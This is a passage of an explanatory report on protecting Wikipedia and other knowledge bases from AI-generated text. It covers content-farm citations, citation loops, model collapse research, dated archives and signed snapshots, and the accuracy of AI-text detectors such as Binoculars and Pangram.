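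So far, few editors use tools that compare claims with sources. The volunteer's tool had 14 active users early in 2026, while people using English Wikipedia's visual editor added citations in 78,460 edits in December 2025 alone. A program that could assess half of those edits would need to handle about one a minute. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion* describes a plan to show warnings to English Wikipedia editors with at least 250 edits, who are better placed than beginners to recognise a false alarm. A related proposal, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider the reference popup as an entry point*, would let readers request a check on any claim.

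### When a machine wrote the source

All these checks, whether by people or programs, only test whether a claim matches the page it cites. If that page is unchecked machine output, the claim can match it and still be false.

French Wikipedia has this problem on a large scale. The French news outlet Next had found 1,000 AI-generated French-language news sites in January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026. The sites imitate the look and vocabulary of the press to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of the French population was visiting the 250 most popular ones by April 2026, up from 25% six months earlier. Next wrote the article jointly with Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France.

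Wikipedia cites 2,187 AI-generated news sites in more than 30,000 references, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Next and Wikimédia France have partnered to remove these sites and block new ones, and volunteers set out to clean up 31 of them in December 2026, one a day. At that rate, clearing all 2,187 would take about six years, and Next receives dozens of new reports every week.

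Next identifies the sites by eye, so its list could contain mistakes. But when volunteers checked an earlier list that it gave Wikipedia, of just over 800 sites the encyclopedia cited, they found no false positives. The count of references does not show how many of the claims are wrong, because a generated article may copy a genuine news report accurately. Truong objects that probably nobody has reread most of the material, so any error the model introduced would remain.

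Chatbots may make such citations more common. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, told Wiki Education's panel that chatbots tend to cite freely available web pages rather than authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. Automated checkers can also read free web pages most easily. The kind of checker described above could therefore approve a sentence that cites a content farm and give no verdict on one that cites a good book.

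### Citation loops

Sometimes a cited source took its claim from Wikipedia. Someone adds an unsupported statement to an article, a journalist or website repeats it, and a later editor cites that publication as proof.

In 2008 a student named Dylan Breves added to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made up the name as a joke. British newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited one of them, a 2010 piece in the Telegraph, as evidence for it. Eric Randall described the case in a 2014 New Yorker article, *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*.

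That sentence would have passed a check against its source, because the newspaper did use the name. The page history shows the loop, since the claim was in the article two years before the cited piece appeared. A checking program could easily compare those dates, but it would need a record of when each claim was added, which a rule that covers only claims and sources would leave out.

Counting sources doesn't protect against errors either. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) describes "Dr. O. Uplavici", a nonexistent author whom medical writers cited for about 50 years. A German journal had listed an 1887 Czech article under its title, *O Uplavici* ("About Dysentery"), and left out the author's name. Others took the title for a person, and an official catalogue later added the doctorate. By then many publications seemed to confirm that Uplavici existed, but all of them went back to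 one mistake, which a researcher traced in 1938.

These errors spread as people copied them one at a time. AI-generated news sites can rewrite Wikipedia articles in bulk, and chatbots pass claims from Wikipedia to readers even more directly. Sage Ross told Wiki Education's panel that chatbots take in new Wikipedia edits quickly, and that this has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to plant a claim.

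Much of this loop occurs in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with articles generated by its model Grok. Many of its articles are adapted from Wikipedia and carry a notice saying so. Wikipedia's rules already forbid editors to cite copies of Wikipedia or publications that rely on it, so those articles can't serve as sources there. The others can't either, because no identifiable person checked them before publication.

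Those rules do not stop Grokipedia from influencing Wikipedia indirectly. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia in some of its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a town might therefore receive a claim that began on Wikipedia and changed when Grok rewrote it. If they paste it into Wikipedia with a footnote to some other page, nothing in the article will mention Grokipedia. Checking that footnote should still catch the claim if the page doesn't support it, but it will not help if the page drew on Grokipedia too.

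### Lists of unreliable sources

Defenders of claim-checking can reply that verifying a claim on Wikipedia has always included judging its source, because the rules call for publications with a reputation for checking facts. A newspaper article drafted by a model and checked by an editor could pass, while a site that publishes whatever a model produces would not. The test is whether somebody checked the source, which is consistent with the principle that authorship alone should not decide whether a claim is accepted.

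Editors can't investigate every publisher from scratch, so they keep shared lists. English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources gives outlets ratings such as "generally unreliable", and a blacklist blocks links to the worst. A script by the editor Headbomb colour-codes links to doubtful sites by severity. With Next's list, volunteers on French Wikipedia could find thousands of bad references without reading the articles that contain them.

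However, the lists cover only a small part of what editors cite. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode* reports one test in which a developer used a Wikimedia model to score the references in the English article on castles. Only three of the article's 16 references led to sites with a rating.

For the rest, the model uses each site's record on Wikipedia, including how well links to it survive later editing. This works for a site that editors have cited for years. The model's documentation advises against using it for sites that Wikipedia has never cited, which would include a new content farm. If nobody recognises the site, its first links may survive long enough to give it a good record. The scores also depend on a published version of the article, so the model can't warn an editor who is about to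 add a bad link.

A list of sites also gives the same rating to everything a publisher puts out. In May 2025, American librarians noticed requests for books that did not exist. El Louadi reports that some readers had found the titles in AI-generated reading lists published by the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer, two established newspapers that a list of content farms would not include.

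## The case for preserving text from before 2022

Some researchers want to preserve text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They argue that dated copies from that time are the only large body of text that readers can presume is human-written. For example, a newspaper's reading list from 2019 may contain mistakes, but it doesn't include books that ChatGPT invented.

Separating human writing from AI writing requires labeling each page or running a detector on it for newer text, but not for a copy saved before 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages open to web crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with a low share before late 2022.

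Ordinary quality filters don't reliably remove machine-made text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a page from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense, ended up in the public training corpus FineWeb. One sentence on the page ended "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet a language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filtering, it let through 3% of the maze pages they tested.

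### Steel from before the bomb

Supporters of preservation often compare old text to old steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, radioactive particles in the air ended up in the metal. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, including steel from the wrecks of German warships scuttled off Scotland in 1919. Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge, applied the comparison to data in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, calling everything from before the cut-off date "safe, fine, clean".

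The programmer John Graham-Cumming named a website after this steel. The site lists sources from before the spread of AI text, including a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, and a copy of public code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020.

Unlike steel made before nuclear testing, an archive of old text can be copied without using it up. But the need for old steel has mostly passed, because radiation in the air fell after countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, and most new steel is now clean enough. Machine-written text doesn't decay as that radiation did, so waiting won't remove it from newer collections.

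In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues worry mainly about competition. Companies that collected data before 2022 can keep training on it, while newcomers have to use what the web contains now. The authors propose that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, hold clean datasets and charge developers for access, with free use for some research.

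Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that nobody needs to set old data aside because the leading AI companies already have it. But this confirms that newcomers are at a disadvantage. They can still download old copies of Wikipedia and of public web crawls, so the data they lack is mostly private, such as the emails and messages that large platforms gathered before 2022.

### Why wordfreq stopped

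wordfreq is a free database of how often people use particular words in many languages. According to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, the data covers usage up to about 2021. In 2024 its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that this would not change, because Speer doubted that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". One source of the data was the open web, where ChatGPT's fondness for "delve" had made the word roughly ten times as common.

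Human authorship matters in itself for a database like wordfreq, which counts the words people choose. Checking claims against sources would not have helped, because an AI-written sentence containing "delve" can be accurate and well cited and still distort the count.

Speer had two reasons besides AI text. X and Reddit had closed off or begun selling data that used to be free, and Speer did not want to do work that could benefit generative AI.

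### How copies of copies lose variety

The main technical reason to keep old text is model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues illustrate it with hats. If 1% of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue, a random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on a sample without red hats will describe only blue ones. If its output then dilutes the share of red hats on the web to 0.5%, the next sample of 20 has a 90% chance of containing none.

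The simplest mathematical case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose variance σ² measures how widely its values spread. Draw n numbers from the curve, then fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is the average squared distance from x̄:

σ̂² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie slightly closer to x̄ than to the true mean because x̄ is calculated from them, so the expected variance of the fitted curve is only (1 − 1/n)σ².

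We then discard the old numbers, draw n new ones from the fitted curve and fit again. After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ². With n = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, about 99% would be left.

Most runs lose more than this average suggests, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 13% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

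Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the expected shrinkage in variance, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Random gains and losses multiply from round to round, so a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 96% of the original variance.

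In text, the values far from the mean correspond to rare words and little-known subjects. A model losing variance in this way would still write fluently about London while it lost information about small towns.

### The experiment of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the effect on a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations.

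"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

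In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. This result is more direct evidence for keeping an archive than the jackrabbit example, because a modest amount of old text prevented most of the damage.

The experiment made collapse more likely than it is in practice. Developers don't normally discard all their data after training a model. The researchers also generated text by beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so removes some variety before the text is used to train the next model. OPT-125m was tiny compared with commercial models even in 2024.

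Even so, the paper concluded that developers need lasting access to original data and a way to tell which new text comes from models. One of its authors had already warned on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that AI startups were turning to the Internet Archive for training data.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. They either replaced the previous data with each model's output or added the output to all the earlier data, including the original data.

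For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they worked out the error exactly. Suppose each batch has T data points, the inputs have d dimensions and the noise has variance σ². The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If new data replaces old, the error after n rounds is n times as large. If data accumulates, the multiplier is instead

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

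which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the model by 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, adds only 1/i² to it.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. For comparison, the last row shows roughly what would happen if every new batch were real.

| Training data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
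|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic only, but as much as if data accumulated | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic batches | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Real data only, with a new batch each round | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic batches add nothing useful. With 99 more batches of real data, the model would have been about a hundred times as accurate. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model doing much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data, and by that definition the third row also counts as collapse.

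Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models. Error rose when they replaced the original data with model output, and stayed level or fell when they kept the original data and added model output to it. However, the "real" data in this test was TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So the test supports keeping the original dataset, but it can't show that the dataset has to be human-written.

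The image models lost some variety even when data accumulated. The faces they generated still differed in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They concluded that future models are unlikely to fail catastrophically, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They still expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. That loss is the more relevant risk for a knowledge base, since a small town or an obscure beetle may appear in only one or two articles.

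### Whether developers need labels

Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all their data and never labelled the synthetic data for the models. Their experiment didn't require telling original data from synthetic data, although Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write in *SynthSentry* that keeping original data alongside synthetic data works only if developers can distinguish them. Developers only have to avoid losing the original data, which an archive can ensure without labels.

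In their work on "strong model collapse", Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues make the strongest case for labels. They argue that even a small constant share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as developers add more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the harmful share as low as 0.1%, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, put it at 1%.

This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, which limits how much worse the models get but doesn't guarantee that they improve. Developers who only want to keep their models from getting worse could manage without labels. Those who expect more data to produce better models would have to remove almost all the synthetic text, which would require labels or a very good detector.

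*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It studies the task of estimating a bell curve's mean from batches that mix real and generated numbers. The estimate converges on the true mean if each batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, and still converges if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

Developers would therefore eventually reach the right answer without labels, but it might take a very long time. Once generated numbers make up more than half of each batch, convergence slows without limit as their share rises, and removing some of them can make the estimate much more accurate. The figure of one in four web pages is below half, but it covers old pages as well as new ones, so the share among new pages is probably higher.

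Developers may also need only an estimate of the share of human data in a collection. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum rate of human data that guarantees stable training. A developer could check whether a collection meets such a minimum by examining a random sample instead of labelling every document.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't need labels. Language models tend to be unusually confident about text they generated themselves, so the method ignores any word, or part of a word, that the model already predicts with high confidence. The researchers tested it on small models over six stages, as the share of real data fell from 100% to about 15%. The models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, so the method delays collapse but doesn't rule it out.

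Myakala and colleagues use a sample of text from before generative AI in place of labels. Their program measures how far the vocabulary and predictability of a collection of unknown origin differ from those of the sample. But in their small test, contamination did not make the trained model less accurate, so they could not show that removing the suspect text helps.

### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of filtering over many rounds. They trained an image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, had it generate more, and used a verifier to reject the poor ones before retraining. After 40 rounds, the model's digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the verifier, the digits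 deteriorated badly.

The model improves because the verifier adds information that the 500 pictures did not contain. The verifier can be a person or a better model. It only has to accept or reject each item, and it doesn't need information about where the item came from.

However, Yi and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, the model eventually converges on the verifier's beliefs. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A verifier that had read about the "Brazilian aardvark" in a newspaper would keep accepting the name, and each new model would learn it.

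If these results carry over to knowledge bases, a developer would benefit more from a label for human-verified text than from one for human-written text. Old archives don't label verified text. A 2019 date on a Wikipedia article is good evidence that people wrote it, but no evidence that anyone checked it against its sources.

### What an old archive lacks

A frozen archive goes out of date. Wikipedia's dump from August 2022 has old population figures and no article about ChatGPT. It also contains mistakes that editors have since corrected. Developers who want a model to answer questions about recent events have to add newer text, so an archive can supply only part of their data.

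Programs also wrote some of the text from before 2022. Lsjbot's millions of Wikipedia articles are easy to filter out, but programs could generate nonsense like that in the Nepenthes maze long before ChatGPT, and some websites were using earlier language models. Much of that material has no record of its origin.

The right cut-off date also depends on the database. Mappers had been adding machine-traced features to OpenStreetMap for years before ChatGPT, so a map from 2022 already contains many of them. It also lacks everything people have built since. Programs had been copying wrong annotations into protein databases for even longer.

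An archive is more reliable as a point of comparison. If the invented sentence about a bridge and a ferry appears in the August 2022 dump, ChatGPT can't have written it. Researchers can also use old text to measure how often detectors mislabel human writing as AI-generated. But if the sentence is missing from the dump, that is only weak evidence that AI wrote it, because people have written a great deal since.

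This case depends on the text being dated correctly. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change, so a web page marked "2019" might be much newer. A copy that an independent library made in 2019 is better evidence that the text existed then.

### Signing snapshots from now on

An organisation can make its current records easier to date later by signing snapshots of its knowledge base. A program calculates a hash of the snapshot, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. The organisation signs the hash with a secret key, and an independent timestamping service records when it received the hash. Years later, anyone with a copy of the snapshot can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the signed one.

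A hash of the whole file would force users to download the whole encyclopedia to check one article. The organisation could instead hash each article separately, combine the hashes in pairs, repeat until one hash remains, and sign that hash. To check one article among seven million, a user would then need only that article, the signed hash and about 23 other hashes.

A signature added in 2026 to a file from 2022 proves only that the file existed in 2026. The best evidence that an older snapshot is unaltered is agreement between copies that independent organisations have held since it was made, along with any hashes published at the time.

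A signature also doesn't show who wrote a passage. A signed snapshot from December 2026 will still contain unlabelled chatbot text, but none of its text can have come from a model or website that first appeared in 2027. An editor could therefore use a snapshot to prove that a claim was on Wikipedia before a newspaper printed it, which would help expose citation loops.

Permanent copies can conflict with the need to delete text. Wikipedia's administrators sometimes hide old revisions that contain private information or libel, but an outside archive may keep them. If each revision had its own hash, an archive could delete the text of one revision and still prove that the rest of the snapshot was unchanged.

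A signed snapshot would be useful as evidence of verification only if it also included the references, edit tags and records of checks that many data files leave out. If an editor recorded in 2026 that a book supported the date given for a bridge, a user in 2036 could use the snapshot to confirm that nobody had added the record later.

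## Can machine origin be detected after the fact?

A dated snapshot can prove that a passage existed before ChatGPT, but it can't show whether a person or a machine wrote a passage added since. If the contributor didn't disclose the origin and the database didn't record it, the content is usually the only evidence. Most detectors either measure how predictable that content is to a language model or learn from examples of human and machine writing.

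### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and usually picks a fairly probable one. Its text therefore tends to be predictable for other models too, while people choose improbable words more often.

Log-perplexity measures this. A program runs a text of L words through a model, notes the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

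log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ

The result is about 0.7 if the model gave every word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave every word a probability of one in a hundred.

A detector that flagged text only for low log-perplexity, meaning predictable wording, would often be wrong because it doesn't have the user's request. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the request but very unlikely to appear together without it. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, so such a detector would miss it.

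Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text, which gives a baseline for how surprising a machine's wording would be there. The score is the ratio of the two:

score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written.

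The method needs no examples of machine-written text, so its developers hoped it would work on models it had not been tested on. In 2024 it detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Later results are uneven. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested it on academic peer reviews, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the human-written ones. It detected 99.1% of the reviews written by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but only 34.5% of those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

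Detectors that rely on predictability can also mistake human writing for machine output when a model has memorised the text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which looks machine-written to these detectors because it appears so often in training data. Old Wikipedia articles carry the same risk, since nearly every model trains on them.

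### Learning from pairs of texts

Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. Its makers, Emi and Spero, started with about 28 million documents that people wrote in 2021 or earlier. For a human essay, they might ask a language model to suggest a title and then write an essay to fit it. The result, which they call a mirror, covers the same subject in the same form, so the classifier has to learn differences in the writing itself.

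Most pairs were so easy to tell apart that adding more at random did not improve the classifier. Emi and Spero therefore ran a partly trained version on their human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written. They generated mirrors of these, added both to the training data and trained the classifier again. This focused the training on the human writing that most resembles a machine's.

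The detector Pangram seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI output. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that it flagged none of 278 reading responses that students had written before ChatGPT's release. That sample can't rule out a small error rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the 278. The research group Epoch AI found no false flags among 495 passages by established authors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a much larger test, in which Pangram 4, a recent commercial version, flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

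Nobody knows how much machine-written text Pangram misses on Wikipedia or in student work. Researchers can measure false flags with text that predates language models, but to measure misses they need text known to be machine-written. They usually generate it themselves, and it may not resemble real contributions, which come from other models and prompts and are often edited. Epoch AI generated 297 passages by giving simple prompts to three 2026 models, and Pangram flagged all of them. It missed some other passages in which the models imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing.

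The rate of misses also changes when new models come out. In 2026, Pangram acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update to fix this. An AI contribution that the detector missed before the update stays in the database unless somebody scans it again.

Trained classifiers can do much worse on material unlike their training data. Dugan and colleagues trained one on a large public collection and tested whether it rated a machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a human one. It did so 99.8% of the time on texts from the same collection and 85.6% of the time on a separate test set. They then built another detector from writing features that can be read as short descriptions, and it ranked 95.3% of the pairs in the separate set correctly. It can also list the features that contributed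 most to a flag, so an accused editor would have something specific to dispute.

### How many flags are right

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written items it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written items it leaves alone, so a detector with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of them. As with the cleanup volunteers' judgements, the share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, the true share of machine-written articles in the collection.

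Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and somebody runs it on 10,000 articles.

| | If 15% are machine-written | If 1% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles | 1,500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 90 |
| Human-written articles | 8,500 | 9,900 |
| False flags | 85 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 48% |

Both columns use the same detector, but a flag is strong evidence at 15%, which is close to WikiProject AI Cleanup's estimate for new articles in early 2026, and about as likely to be wrong as right at 1%. Flags may therefore become less reliable without an editor noticing when the editor moves from new articles by unknown accounts to the work of trusted contributors.

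A developer who wants human-written training data is concerned instead with the machine text that remains after filtering. In the first column, the detector leaves 8,565 articles unflagged, and 150 of them are machine-written. Removing every flagged article would cut the machine-written share from 15% to about 1.8%, which is still above the 0.1% to 1% that some researchers on model collapse consider harmful. The detector would need a sensitivity of over 94% to bring the share below 1%, and over 99.4% to bring it below 0.1%.

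### From the flagged share to the true share

Somebody who only wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written can correct for the detector's errors. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false ones:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

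In the first column of the table, the detector flagged 1,435 of 10,000 articles, or 14.35%. The formula gives (0.1435 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.1335 ÷ 0.89, or exactly 15%.

The answer is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The next table uses the same flagged share of 14.35% with different assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
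|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 15% |
| 60% | 1% | 22.6% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 11.5% |

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) applied half of this correction in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, an early estimate for Wikipedia. They collected 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and a comparison set from before March 2022. They set two detectors, Binoculars and the commercial GPTZero, to flag no more than about 1% of the older articles. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%), and subtracting the expected false flags left 4.36%.

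That subtraction gives the formula's numerator. Brooks and colleagues could not do the division because they had no real examples of machine-written Wikipedia articles to measure sensitivity with. They therefore presented the result as a lower bound. If GPTZero detected only half of the machine-written articles, for example, the true share would have been about 9%.

They also read the page histories of the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business or website, and another eight pushed a political point of view. Others were well organised and well cited, and seem to have been written by people who knew their subject and used a model to write. At least three were declared translations. In the Italian edition, one prolific editor had translated 57 articles from French. Binoculars flagged all of them, while GPTZero flagged none. The flags might reflect machine translation,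 which many projects permit, rather than chatbot writing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies the same method on a much larger scale, to 5.1 million pages saved between January 2019 and August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It treats flags on pages from before 2022 as false, because so little machine text was online then. This provides error rates for ordinary web pages instead of test texts.

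A detector can wrongly flag a much larger share of real web pages than of test texts. An open version of Pangram was set to flag 1% of human-written test texts. On real pages from before 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

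After correcting for such errors by language, page length and type of site, they estimated the share at 24% of pages for August 2026. It was 27.5% among the least connected sites and 11.6% in the most central group, a few hundred heavily linked domains that include Wikimedia's. The 11.6% covers the whole group, so it isn't an estimate for Wikipedia.

The weak point is again sensitivity, the share of machine text that a detector catches. The web contains no labelled machine text, so the researchers estimated sensitivity from test collections, many of them written by models from 2023. For languages other than English, they had only one collection, and the open Pangram model caught only 36.3% of the machine text in it. If the model catches a larger share on the web, the true prevalence in those languages is lower than they estimated.

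Binoculars was of little use on these pages. In the fitted statistical model, it flagged machine-written pages hardly more often than human-written ones. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to about 1, which makes the denominator of the correction formula almost zero, and collecting more data would not make the resulting estimate usable.

### Text that a model only helped to write

Many tests of detectors use whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line request, but Wikipedia editors more often use models for part of the work. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 12 detectors on editing tasks that Wikipedia editors described in surveys. Models wrote the opening paragraph of a section from retrieved sources, continued a paragraph that a person began, summarised an article for its introduction, or rewrote a biased passage in a neutral tone. The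 benchmark has 152,910 texts written by six models in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, each paired with a human version.

Four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, were each more than 93% accurate on whole articles that GPT-4o wrote from a simple prompt. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Half of the texts were human-written, so guessing would have scored 50%. Across all the detectors, Quaremba and colleagues reported an average drop of 10–40% from earlier benchmarks.

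Classifiers trained on the editing tasks did much better, averaging about 80% to 92% on paragraphs and summaries. They scored only about 65% on single rewritten sentences, which contain less text to judge and keep most of the original wording.

The classifiers' performance depended heavily on their training data. A classifier trained on editing tasks also recognised whole machine-written articles, reviews and news stories. One trained on whole articles did badly on the editing tasks, partly because it relied on superficial clues such as the symbols that mark section headings. Training on one editing task didn't transfer well to the others either, so Quaremba and colleagues recommend training on a mixture.

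The study did not test Pangram or other commercial detectors, and the models it used are now old. Its results don't show how well Pangram detects a chatbot's rewrite of a person's paragraph, but an accuracy figure from whole generated articles can't show this either.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds no consistent pattern in the measurable style of text that a model has edited, so this kind of rewriting may be difficult to detect. Single words can still reveal the editing. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human writing, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common. But a later copyeditor can remove these clues by replacing the words.

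### Using what the platform knows

A detector for Stack Overflow answers can also use the question, which Binoculars lacks. In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector around the question. They took 6,000 questions with good human answers from before ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo write two more answers to each. One was a reference answer with many typical chatbot traits, such as formal wording and long explanations. The other was a more varied imitation of what users might post, sometimes in a human tone and with telltale words removed.

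The researchers trained a neural network to place the imitation close to the reference answer and the human answer far from it. To judge a new post, the program generates a reference answer to the same question and measures how close the post is to it. If the question calls for unusual words, they should appear in the reference answer too, so the capybara problem matters less.

Ma and colleagues found that SOGPTSpotter outperformed GPTZero and several other detectors. They also reported suspicious answers on the live site to moderators, who removed 47. The removals show that moderators found the flags useful, but not that ChatGPT wrote those answers, and nobody counted the machine-written answers that the program missed. The human examples were accepted answers by users with high reputations. A beginner's long, formal explanation may look less like those examples and more like the reference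 answer.

In map data, a road's shape and upload time can offer clues to whether a machine helped draw it. Andorful and colleagues trained programs to recognise AI-assisted roads in OpenStreetMap, mainly to find out how much the missing tags matter. The programs did best when each test road was entirely machine-made or entirely human-made, and worse on real edits, in which a mapper had accepted a machine's suggestion and then changed it.

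Adding the times of edits improved the results, but HeiGIT reports that these time patterns were unstable and could change quickly. A pattern in upload times may reflect one company's mapping campaign and end when the campaign does. The programs may therefore be most useful soon after a road is added, which is also when a tag would be easiest to attach.

### One share, many unknown records

Correcting an estimate doesn't correct the individual flags behind it. In the example with 1,435 flags, a statistician can subtract the 85 false ones from the total without knowing which articles they are, but that doesn't help an editor decide whether to delete a particular flagged article.

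Detectors can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, which is good enough for many industry-wide studies. They disagreed on the other 118, and in 108 of those Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. The scores alone can't show which detector was right about any of the 118.

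Agreement between two detectors can be strong evidence of machine origin if they make different mistakes. When Brooks and colleagues tested older Wikipedia articles, GPTZero wrongly flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with no overlap. Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles, about nine times as many as expected by chance. But at least one detector flagged 207, so an editor who acted only on agreement would have ignored more than three-quarters of the flagged articles.

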